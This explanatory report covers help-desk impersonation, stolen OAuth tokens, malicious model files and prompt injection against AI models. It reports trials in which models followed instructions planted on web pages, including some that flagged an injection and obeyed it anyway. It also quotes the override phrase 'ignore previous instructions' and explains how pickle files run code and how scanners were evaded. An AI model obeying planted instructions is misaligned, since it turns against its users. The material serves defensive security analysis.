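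The victims' descriptions of their attackers should be read with some caution. Clorox has to prove gross negligence, so describing a simple attack helps its case. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) quotes the company's claim in the complaint that Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy". M&S was answering to Parliament and its shareholders, and being fooled by a sophisticated attacker is less embarrassing. The callers may have been more alike than the two accounts suggest.

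### Why the calls work

Security trainers usually say that such calls work through authority and urgency. A caller claims to be a senior manager, or says that a deal will collapse unless the account works in ten minutes. Many callers also use pretexting, building trust with an invented story before making the request. The Clorox extracts contain little of this. The caller posed as an ordinary employee who couldn't log in, and help desks exist mainly to help such people.

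The agent's incentives probably matter more. BeyondMachines' *Clorox sues Cognizant over 2023 cyberattack* says help desks are under pressure to please customers and close tickets quickly. It gives no data, but the reasoning is easy to follow. If one caller in 10,000 is an impostor, an agent who never checks anybody makes the right decision 99.99% of the time, finishes calls sooner and gets fewer complaints. Checking everyone would annoy 9,999 honest callers for each impostor caught. Unless a supervisor listens to the recordings, the agent who skips the checks will look like the better employee until an attack happens.

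In a call-back, the agent ends the call, looks up the employee's number in the company's records and dials it. An impostor may know the employee's manager, birthday and staff number, but the new call goes to the real employee. The check fails if the attacker has already changed the number on file, as the Clorox caller did, so changing a number needs at least as strict a check as resetting a password. An employee who has lost their phone needs another check, such as a call to their manager, also on a number from the records.

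None of the three companies has published figures on how many impostors a call-back would stop, so the case for call-backs rests on this reasoning. The Co-op's experience does show that questions are a poor substitute, and that fast detection can limit the damage when the help desk mistakenly helps an impostor.

### Cloned voices

Software can now imitate a particular person's voice from a recording. This matters most when the listener knows the voice, as in a small firm, or when an agent phones a manager to confirm a request. An agent at an outsourced desk has probably never heard the employee speak, so an attacker can use their own voice. Neither Norman nor Elsey mentioned a cloned voice when describing how the attackers got in, and there is no mention of one in the reported extracts from Clorox's complaint.

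Cloning does weaken one obvious improvement, asking suspicious callers to appear on video or match a stored recording of their voice. The fake selfie videos reported in the Instagram case imitated faces, but a help desk that relied on recognising voices would have the same weakness. Cloning is less of a threat to a call-back, which checks who has the phone rather than how they sound.

### People and models as gatekeepers

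A help-desk agent and a support model can have the same power to reset an account, but an attacker faces different conditions with each. Measuring how often a single attempt succeeds against each requires controlled trials. The cases are more useful for understanding what happens before and after the attempt.

| | Human desk | Model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | Minutes of a caller's time, often on a recorded line | Seconds, and a program can repeat it | Reasoning |
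| One script for every copy | Reusable, but each victim needs research | Reusable until the operator changes something | Incidents |
| Learning from a colleague's warning | Possible, if the warning arrives | Only if someone changes its instructions or data | Incidents for people, reasoning for models |
| Noticing something odd | Possible, often not acted on | Possible, unreliable | A few incidents, mostly reasoning |
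| Speed of a fix | Slow, person by person | Immediate once the fix exists | Incidents, partly allegation |

The difference in effort is likely to shrink. A program that speaks convincingly can make hundreds of calls at once, so a human help desk would lose much of the protection it gets from the effort of calling.

People also vary less than one might expect. The same approach worked on Clorox's desk at least five times, and related ones worked at two other companies. But the attackers could not use one call on thousands of victims, whereas the Instagram request could be reused that way by changing only the username. If Meta is right that the fault lay in ordinary code, this shows the danger of automating a reset without a proper check, but shows little about the model itself.

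People's main advantage over a model should be that they talk to each other. A help-desk worker who has just dealt with a suspicious caller can warn the whole room, whereas a model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the others. In Britain, however, M&S discovered its intruders on 19 April and announced the attack on 22 April, and an impersonator still got into the Co-op on 25 April. M&S had shared its information with the National Cyber Security Centre so that other retailers could be alerted. The Co-op knew from the media that M&S had been disrupted, but it did not learn the details until it had contained its own attack. At Clorox, even earlier calls on the same day did not put the help-desk staff on their guard.

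Clorox says the request to reset the second proof of identity, straight after two lost passwords, should have been a red flag. A person or a model could have noticed it, and one model did refuse a malicious instruction from the automated attacker hackerbot-claw. But the record of breaches is a biased sample for judging either, because it consists almost entirely of cases where nobody noticed. When a help desk agent becomes suspicious and hangs up, there is no lawsuit and usually no news report.

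The evidence on fixes is better. According to CPO Magazine, Clorox claims that Cognizant's internal notes marked its help-desk staff as "educated" about the new reset procedure in February 2023, six months before the calls. Meta's same-day repair, if it worked as Meta says, protected every user at once, though preparing a fix can take months, as it did with EchoLeak. Clorox could have had the same advantage with human agents if the reset button had stayed locked until MyID confirmed the caller's identity. That one software change would have applied to every agent from the next call onwards, whether or not they remembered their training.

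## Stolen tokens and malicious model files: attacks on the software around a model

Attackers can also exploit an AI product without deceiving a model or a help desk. In August 2025 an intruder used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat product for company websites, to copy customer records from many companies. A malicious model file instead runs the attacker's code on the computer that loads it, before the model produces any output. Both attacks rely on conventional software, but adding AI can expose a company to them.

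### How a chat product comes to hold tokens

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, puts a chat window on a company's website. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, used Drift to let website visitors get in touch. Staff who follow up such enquiries often work in Salesforce, an online service where companies keep customer records and support requests. According to The Record, companies typically connect Drift to Salesforce and other systems to keep track of their dealings with customers.

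The connection uses OAuth, which FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* describes as a standard way to give an outside program access to an account without sharing the password. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an administrator opens Drift's settings, clicks "Connect Account", logs in to Salesforce and authorises the connection. Salesforce then issues Drift an access token, which Drift sends with each request, and a refresh token, which Drift can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The connection can therefore last for months without anyone logging in again.

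Website visitors write at all hours, so Drift has to keep the tokens where its own programs can use them. Anyone who copies a token can normally use it too, and Salesforce doesn't ask for a password or a code from a phone because the administrator supplied those when setting up the connection. A thief who wanted the records of 500 companies might therefore get them by breaking into Drift once instead of breaking into 500 Salesforce accounts.

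### From a GitHub account to the customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, to investigate and published the findings on its Trust Center. The intrusion began on 22 March 2025. Between March and June, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. The intruder also searched for secrets and copied some that developers had stored in environment variables. The intruder then got into Drift's account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, and obtained the tokens for customers' connections.

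After the first findings, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub or AWS. Mandiant's final summary says the intruder used Salesloft's personal access tokens for GitHub, but not how the intruder obtained them. The secrets copied from the environment variables may have included a key to the AWS account, which would explain the AWS access, but the summary doesn't mention one.

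*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The intruder then searched the data for secrets that could open other systems, such as passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Long-term AWS keys are easy to find because they all begin with AKIA.

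Cloudflare used logs to reconstruct the theft of its own data. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August. Over the next two days they listed the types of record in the account, counted the customers and users, and looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow. They came back on 16 August to count the support cases. The next morning they exported the text of those cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done.

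Attackers can find secrets in support cases because customers with a technical problem sometimes paste in a key or a log file. Cloudflare never asked customers to do this, but it found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had used them. On 9 August, three days before getting into Cloudflare's records, the intruder had tried a different Cloudflare customer's token. That token was invalid, and Cloudflare suggests it may have come from another Drift customer.

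Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn that it was affected until 23 August. Salesloft said at first the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised.

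Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. This is the best available figure for the size of the theft, but it may include companies from which the intruder took nothing. Cloudflare's account refers to "hundreds".

### Whether the AI mattered

The published findings do not mention the intruder sending anything to Drift's chatbot, and no step in the attack needed a model. A chat window with fixed replies would also have needed a connection to Salesforce to record enquiries, and its owner would have held the same kind of token.

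The same thing had already happened to products without a chatbot. GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) reported that an attacker had used stolen OAuth tokens to download data from dozens of organisations. The tokens belonged to Heroku, which runs customers' applications, and Travis CI, which tests their code. Both services need access to customers' code, as Drift needed access to customers' records.

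Microsoft (2026) places the Drift theft in a series of similar attacks on Salesforce customers. In November 2025 the attackers used connections belonging to Gainsight, whose applications also connect to Salesforce. TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies affected* reports that this attack stemmed from the Drift theft and may have affected more than 200 Salesforce accounts. Another attack in the series hit Klue, a market intelligence company, in June 2026. FINRA's alert says the intruder used a stolen service credential to get in and took tokens for at least nine other products, including Slack, Zoom and Google Drive. More than a dozen organisations, including several security companies, confirmed that they were affected.

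The earliest attacks in Microsoft's series used voice phishing. A caller posing as IT support talked employees through authorising a malicious program disguised as one of Salesforce's own tools. The attacker gained the same kind of access as in the Drift theft, but had to deceive someone at each company.

So the theft did not depend on AI, but AI can make such thefts more common or more damaging, because an assistant becomes more useful as its owner connects it to more services and gives it more permissions in each. A chat window that only records enquiries needs permission to add a contact, while one that answers questions about earlier problems also needs permission to read old support cases. And when companies try out many new AI products, more vendors hold their tokens.

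A 2026 breach at the web hosting company Vercel illustrates this better than Drift does. Context AI, a small company, had released office tools in which AI agents could act in a user's other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026). In March an intruder got into Context AI's systems and probably took some users' OAuth tokens, one of which was then used to get into Vercel's Google Workspace.

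Vercel (2026) says that the intruder took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and eventually read some customers' environment variables. Customers can mark these variables as sensitive so that no one can read them back, but the ones the intruder read had not been marked. Context AI points out that Vercel's own settings allowed an employee to grant such broad access. Any office program could have requested the same permissions, but users are more likely to grant them to an agent meant to work across many applications, because its need for them is more plausible.

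Existing kinds of defence can counter these attacks. Salesloft says that genuine requests from Drift come only from a published list of internet addresses. Rejecting Drift's tokens from any other address would have stopped the logins to Cloudflare's records, which came from rented servers not on the list. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions. They would be less useful against an intruder who could send requests from Drift's own servers, so how much each token allows also matters.

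### Why loading a model file can run code

Many developers download models, such as one that sorts a shop's email, from a public hub where anyone can upload them. A model file consists mostly of numbers, but the format in which they are stored determines whether the file is safe to open.

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects from a running program. PyTorch, a popular library for building models, has long used it for model files. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the risks of using such libraries. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which Python carries out in order as it loads the file. Some objects cannot be rebuilt just by copying values. A table of numbers, for example, needs a function that reserves memory and arranges the numbers in rows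 and columns. The format therefore lets a file specify functions for Python to call, and by default these can be almost any functions that Python can find.

| Instruction | Ordinary model file | Malicious model file |
|---|---|---|
| Find a function by name | One that builds a table of numbers | One that runs a shell command |
| Prepare its inputs | The size of the table and where its numbers are | "Download this program and start it" |
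| Call the function | The table appears in memory | The attacker's program starts |
| Carry on | Build the next table | Build the real model's tables |

Because of the last row, the model loads and works normally, so the victim may not notice that the attacker's program is running with all the rights of the person who loaded the file. Checking the model's answers would not reveal the attack, which would work even if the model never followed malicious instructions. Like the package in the Cline attack, which could run a script during installation, the file can run code on the victim's machine, but people expect a package to contain code and may think of a model as data.

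Safer formats leave out the instructions. The best known is safetensors, developed by Hugging Face, which runs the largest public model hub. A safetensors file begins with a number giving the length of its header. The header lists each table's name, its dimensions, the type of number it holds and its position in the file. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves. If the header describes a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns with two bytes per number, the loader checks that the table takes up exactly 2,000,000 bytes and copies them into memory. The format has no way to name a function for the loader to call.

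The safetensors format protects only against code in the weights file. The loader could still have a bug, and some models come with separate Python files that the user has to run. The weights themselves can also be harmful. If someone trained a model on poisoned documents like those in Souly and colleagues' experiments, saving it as safetensors would preserve the hidden trigger.

PyTorch has also made its pickle files safer to open. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has by default let them call only functions on an approved list. Earlier versions offered the same protection as an option, but a researcher found a way to run code despite it. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw, so anyone relying on the option in an older version had to upgrade.

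### Malicious files on Hugging Face

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face. Each contained a pickle file that connected to an address on the internet and gave whoever controlled that address a command line on the victim's computer. Hugging Face was checking uploads with Picklescan, a tool that looks for dangerous functions, but had not marked either model as unsafe.

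The files were damaged just after the malicious instructions. Python runs a pickle file's instructions as it reads them, so the attacker's code would have run before Python reached the damage and stopped with an error. Picklescan failed on the damaged files without reporting the dangerous function that came before the damage. The files were also compressed in a format that PyTorch could not open directly, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. This is one reason to agree with ReversingLabs that they looked more like a test than an attack in progress. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of hearing about them, and Picklescan's developers changed it to handle damaged files.

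Hugging Face has since added more scanners. By the end of 2025 it was using tools from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog and from VirusTotal, as well as its own checks. But in December 2025 JFrog described three more ways to get a malicious file past Picklescan, all of which Picklescan's developers had already fixed. In one, an error in the compressed file made Picklescan stop scanning, although PyTorch would open the same file without an error.

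Cases like these are likely to recur, because a scanner has to interpret every file exactly as the loader does, and an attacker can use any difference to hide malicious code. The scanner also has to know which of the very many functions a Python program can call are dangerous. A list of approved functions is more reliable than a list of forbidden ones, but it rejects some harmless models that use unusual functions. If a model's weights are stored in the safetensors format, the scanner does not have to check that file for dangerous functions.

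Developers often don't know much about the origin of the files they load. Ma and colleagues collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, but only 2,008 stated which models they used, naming 2,975 in total. The researchers found another 106,236 models by tracing records of which models had been adapted from which others. Someone who adapts a malicious model runs its code when they load it. The adapted copy will not normally contain that code, because PyTorch writes a new file, but by then the attacker may control the computer used to make the copy.

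### A year of security advisories

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied a broader set of flaws in the software around models. They used GitHub's security advisories, which describe flaws in open-source packages and list the affected versions. They searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295 matches. After checking what each affected package did, they set aside 35 advisories for packages that had little to do with language models. They then examined a random sample of 100 of the remaining 260 by hand.

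Shifat and colleagues looked at the flaws in two ways, first using the standard catalogue of programming weaknesses that GitHub's advisories already use. Across all 295 advisories, the most common weakness was code injection, with 24 cases. Command injection and the unsafe loading of stored objects, the weakness behind malicious pickle files, had 22 each. By this catalogue, they found no new kind of programming weakness specific to language models.

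For the second, two of the researchers separately labelled the 100 sampled advisories using a list of risk categories for language-model applications from the security organisation OWASP. An advisory could have several labels. The most common was "supply chain", which covers flaws in the packages and services that an application depends on and applied to 44 advisories. "Excessive agency", where a model has more power than it should, applied to 20, and prompt injection to 18. Twelve involved software that used a model's output without checking it.

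The study gives no count of the flaws that depended on the model, but we can estimate it from the figures for overlapping labels. The last three labels all concern what goes into a model or what its output can do. Some advisories have two or three of these labels, so adding the totals would count those advisories more than once. Correcting for this gives 18 + 12 + 20 − 10 − 10 − 8 + 7 = 29. By this measure, the model played a part in 29 of the 100 flaws, and the other 71 were ordinary flaws in the software around it.

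The count depends on which advisories are included. Counting only prompt injection gives 18. Adding the seven advisories about poisoned data or models to the 29 gives 36, although most of those seven also involved the unsafe loading of stored objects. The labels also required judgement, and the two researchers agreed well but not perfectly. The "excessive agency" label may include tools that an attacker could have reached without the model.

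Even the 29 usually involved an ordinary flaw that the model could reach, as in Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's study. In one advisory that Shifat and colleagues describe, an attacker's prompt influences the inputs that a model gives to a tool, and the tool passes them to a part of the system that executes them. This would count as command injection in the catalogue of weaknesses. A programmer can fix it the same way as the flaw with GitHub issue titles in shell commands, and the fix works even if the attacker still deceives the model.

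The sample probably understates the share of attacks that have no such fix. Advisories describe faults in particular versions of a package, and about four in five of those faults had been fixed when Shifat and colleagues collected the advisories. The study covers only GitHub's advisories for open-source packages, so it leaves out flaws in hosted products such as Copilot. It would also leave out the Drift theft, because the stolen tokens worked as designed. An advisory records a flaw whether or not anyone has used it, so the count of 71 ordinary flaws does not measure how often attackers use such flaws.

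## How often people and models are deceived in trials

Trial organisers count failed attempts as well as successful ones, whereas breach records include only the successes. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and record who clicks, and AI developers and academics test models in a similar way. The resulting percentages measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. Even a low percentage can leave an attacker with a good chance of success.

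### Ten fake emails at a medical centre

In 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent its employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results for 19,789 employees. Employees failed if they clicked the link in the email.

The centre mainly wanted to know whether training helps, so it randomly divided the employees into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw a training page. The page was either fixed text or an interactive exercise, and it covered either phishing in general or the email that had just deceived them. Employees in the fifth group who clicked saw only an error message.

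The trained groups clicked, on average, only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The lure, meaning the story an email tells to get a click, mattered far more. An email about an Outlook password was clicked on by 1.8% of recipients, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Click rates varied greatly even between similar subjects, as only 7.6% clicked on an email about enrolling for staff benefits. The average click rate, weighted by each lure's number of recipients, was 12.7%.

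The training had a weak effect partly because people ignored it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on later lures than those who did not, although people who finish such exercises may be more careful anyway. The compulsory annual security course had no detectable effect. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

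*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports an even worse result from an earlier trial. Half of the participants were shown a training page when they fell for a simulated phishing email. That half went on to click 3,593 times, against 3,087 times for the other half. Ho and colleagues, who put the size of that trial at 14,000 employees over 15 months, note that it used a fixed page. In San Diego too, employees who completed several fixed pages were more likely to click afterwards. Overall, training helped slightly in San Diego and did slight harm in the earlier trial, and neither result supports relying on it.

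Failures also accumulated in the San Diego trial. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked on a lure, and by the end of the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided seven lures and then clicked on the last one.

These rates apply only to emails that reach an inbox. The medical centre had set its mail system to let the simulated emails through, whereas a real phishing email has to get past its filters.

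### Lures by telephone and text message

In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the median success rate of simulated phishing was 40% higher for phone calls and text messages than for emails. Both rates were low. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives medians of 2% by phone and 1.4% by email, a difference of six people in every thousand.

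The phone figure comes from only 35 campaigns. Verizon's team wrote that it struggled to find companies that run them, and some of the data came from Keepnet, which sells phishing simulations. The choice of lures could easily account for a gap of 0.6 percentage points, since it moved the click rate by 29 points in San Diego. The figure is therefore weak evidence that phone lures work better than email, although they may well do so.

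A simulated campaign is also a poor guide to attacks like the one on Clorox, because it has to treat many employees in roughly the same way. The Clorox caller could respond to whatever the help-desk agent said and call back to ask for more.

### Instructions planted on web pages

An attacker can leave instructions on a web page and wait for a model to read them, whereas a phishing email has to be sent to someone. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measured how common this is by searching about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses and looked for 3,963 telltale phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

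More than half of the matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. After checking, the researchers had 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Their headline total of roughly 15,300 also includes injections they found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They searched those specifically for injections, so the extra cases don't show how common injections are.

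Only 13 of the injections in the full collection were meant to steal data. Another 8,894 were meant to disrupt the model, usually by making it produce nonsense such as random numbers. There were 4,093 instructions not to use personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 injections meant to expose automated visitors, for instance by getting any AI to include a certain word in its reply. A further 1,521 promoted a product, a website or a job candidate. In 78% of cases, the instruction came from the site's own operator, who often wanted to keep AI systems away.

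Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of Common Crawl, in which a model sorted the matches before people reviewed them. Google found pranks, attempts to influence AI search results and notices meant to deter AI agents. The few attempts to steal data or delete files were crude, and many looked like experiments. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals.

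Identical wording in prompt injections on different websites is not good evidence of organised crime, because website owners also copy from one another. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes researchers at the security company Forcepoint, who say that such repetition suggests "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Khodayari and colleagues also found a great deal of repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of cases. But one of these templates, which merely asks the model to repeat a fixed piece of text for ever, appeared on 1,018 different hosts.

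Both searches probably missed the more skilful attempts, so the figure of eight pages per million is a minimum. A search for stock phrases would not have found the EchoLeak email, which read like an ordinary request to a colleague. A website can also show its injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. Neither search covered private email, the route used in EchoLeak.

### Thirteen models reading those pages

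Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections worked. They picked 100 different injections at random, along with a page containing each one, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read all the answers to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

It had done so in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The format of the page made a clear difference:

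| Format | What the model received | Followed the instruction | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words alone | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | A description of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The source code and the server's technical headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text did worst, at 8.0%. The other groups of models followed between 2.4% and 3.4% of instructions in plain text.

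Khodayari and colleagues think more structured formats help because they show the model that a passage is hidden from human readers. Plain text removes those signs, so the instruction looks like part of the article. The last column of the table suggests another explanation, that source code is long and some models ran out of room. But snapshots caused few such failures and still had a rate of only 1.1%, so the structure probably does help.

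The plain-text figure may be too low. Converting a page to plain text normally removes comments in the source code, and it leaves out the server's headers. If some of the 100 instructions were in those places, the models given plain text never received them.

Proprietary models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of their trials, far more often than small models did. But in six trials, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, for example by warning about the page while also giving the output that the instruction called for.

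The models resisted this material fairly well, but it was not very demanding. The commands in these pages were mostly short and blunt, and there was no sign that their writers had tested them on the models in the trial. The models also had no tools, so the trial could not show whether an agent would have done something harmful.

### Attackers who adapt, and developers' own tests

A determined attacker keeps changing the text until something works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) attacked 12 published defences in this way and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. A defence's score against a fixed list of old attacks is therefore almost no guide to how it will do against an attacker who adapts to it.

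Some developers now report tests with adaptive or automated attackers in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against the version called Sol. In a direct attack, the attacker is the user. Indirect attacks succeeded much more often in OpenAI's tests, averaging 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The indirect figures matter more for a product like Copilot, which outsiders normally reach through email.

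Anthropic's results show that how easily a model can be deceived depends on what it is doing. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

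Later models did better on several of Anthropic's tests. Adaptive attacks in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), which cites the June system card for Fable 5. In the same card, Anthropic says the closely related Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection test run by an outside company, Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes, but adds that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

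The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Each developer chose its own tests and had a commercial interest in low numbers. OpenAI also built the attacker used in its direct attacks, and a model can learn to resist one attacker without resisting others equally well. Gray Swan's test is more persuasive for this reason. Percentages from different developers aren't comparable because the attacks, tasks and number of attempts differ.

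All of these models have successors. Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2 has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists among the topics of his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Why a click rate is not an attack success rate

An average lure drew clicks from 12.7% of San Diego employees, and 3.77% of indirect attacks worked on Sol. These rates do not show that the model is three times as hard to deceive as the employees.

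A click is only an early step in a phishing attack, because the victim usually still has to enter a password. *Phishing in Organizations* recorded 6,680 clicks and 4,885 of what it called dangerous actions, so roughly a quarter of the clicks might have done no harm. An attack success rate, by contrast, includes only completed attacks, although the attacker's goal may be as minor as getting a model to write nonsense instead of a summary.

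Success rates for people and models are also measured from different starting points. An employee who was on holiday and never opened the email counts as having resisted it, whereas in most tests of models the attacker's text is certain to reach the model. A real attacker would first have to get the text there, as the EchoLeak attack did with a long email.

The attackers also differed in effort. The San Diego lures were ready-made emails that did not change when people ignored them, while GPT-Red had been trained to find attacks that work. A fairer comparison might have a skilled caller spend several hours on each employee, and the success rate would almost certainly be higher than 12.7%.

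None of these trials gave people and agents the same lures. A trial could do this by giving an employee and an agent the same inbox and the same task, such as paying the week's invoices, and counting how often each sent money to the attacker. It would still leave out attacks that work only on people or only on agents, which may be the ones a real attacker would choose. Examples are a convincing phone voice, which is no use against an agent that only reads email, and white text on a white background, which a person never sees.

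### Repeated attempts

A low success rate protects a target only if the attacker gives up early. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 100 messages independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. When the success rate is small, this chance depends almost entirely on the success rate multiplied by the number of messages. A defence that halves the success rate therefore makes the attacker send about twice as many messages for the same chance of success. This is a serious obstacle for someone making phone calls by hand but hardly hinders a program that sends emails.

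At a 3.77% success rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 18 independent attempts. At 0.05%, it would take nearly 1,400. The lower rate is a substantial improvement, particularly if the system detects repeated attacks and blocks the sender, but without such a limit, 1,400 emails is not very many to send.

The formula also shows why a small gain from training does little to protect a company. If 20 employees receive a lure that 10% of people click, the chance that at least one of them clicks is 88%. Reducing the click rate by San Diego's 1.7 points, to 8.3%, lowers that chance only to 82%.

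Real attempts are not fully independent, so the formula overestimates how many employees were deceived in the San Diego trial. The average employee received about 7.5 emails. At 12.7% per email, independent attempts would have caught about 64% of employees at least once, but the actual share was 56%. Some people are less careful than others, so some of the successful emails caught people who had already been caught. The error is modest, which fits Ho and colleagues' observation that avoiding one lure is a poor predictor of whether someone will avoid the next.

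The formula is much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.6. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would give a 79% chance of at least one success after eight attempts and near certainty after 30. In Anthropic's test, the success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

The likely explanation is that the test mixed easy and hard situations. Suppose an attack works 75% of the time in a fifth of the situations, 5% of the time in three-fifths, and never in the rest. The first attempt then succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 18%. After 200 attempts, the attacker has succeeded in nearly all of the first two groups, or about 80% of situations. These made-up numbers are close to the measured ones. If this is roughly what happened, attempts beyond 200 would have helped the attacker little, but a defender could not rely on the 17.8% first-attempt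 rate, because an attacker who kept trying would succeed in most situations.

Readers of a system card need to know what a percentage measures. Anthropic's test of Fable 5 in coding allowed 200 attempts in each scenario. If the reported 0.41% is the success rate of a single attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is very hard to deceive in that setting.

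### A thousand employees and a thousand copies of a model

The same formula applies to many targets instead of many attempts. Suppose an attacker sends one lure to 1,000 employees and each has a 1% chance of falling for it, independently of the others. On average ten will, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000, so an attacker who needs only one employee to fall for it is practically certain to succeed.

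Now suppose that 1,000 companies use copies of one model with the same instructions and settings, and that any given lure has a 1% chance of deceiving that model. Each lure again deceives ten copies on average. But if the copies behave identically, about one lure in 100 deceives all 1,000 copies and the rest deceive none.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between two targets that receive the same lure, so that ρ is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The number of targets deceived then has a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of

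√( n p (1 − p) (1 + (n − 1) ρ) )

With n = 1,000 and p = 1%, this is about 3 when ρ = 0 and about 99 when ρ = 1.

Employees are not completely independent, because a good lure raises every employee's chance of being deceived. A rough estimate of ρ comes from the click rates of the ten San Diego lures. Their variance, 0.0089, divided by p(1 − p), which is 0.11 at their average, gives about 0.08. That would raise the standard deviation in the example from 3 to 28. Still, even the best San Diego lure deceived fewer than a third of its recipients.

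Copies of a model should have a much higher ρ, though probably below 1. Companies give their copies different instructions, tools and documents, and the software may add some randomness to the output. In Khodayari and colleagues' trial, changing only the format of a page could determine whether an instruction worked.

The difference matters most to an attacker who can practise. Suppose an attacker writes 100 lures, each with a 1% chance of working, and sends them all to 1,000 employees. If every result is independent, the 100,000 emails deceive about 634 people at least once. But about 990 people do not fall for the first lure, and any of them might report it. If 1,000 companies instead use identical copies of a model, the attacker can test the lures privately on their own copy. There is a 63% chance that at least one works, in which case the attacker can send it to all 1,000 companies. The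 average number of victims is again 634, but no company receives a failed attempt that could warn it.

The average success rate is 1% in both of these situations, so it can't be used to tell them apart. A developer could do so by reporting, for each attack that worked, how often the same text also worked on copies with different instructions and tasks.

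## Limiting a model with ordinary code: the CaMeL design

In trials, training makes models harder to deceive, but some attacks still work. CaMeL, a design for agents, assumes that attackers will sometimes deceive a model and uses ordinary code to limit the consequences. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in a widely used test, but agents that use it complete fewer tasks.

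### A planner, a reader and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. Willison explains how the new design works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

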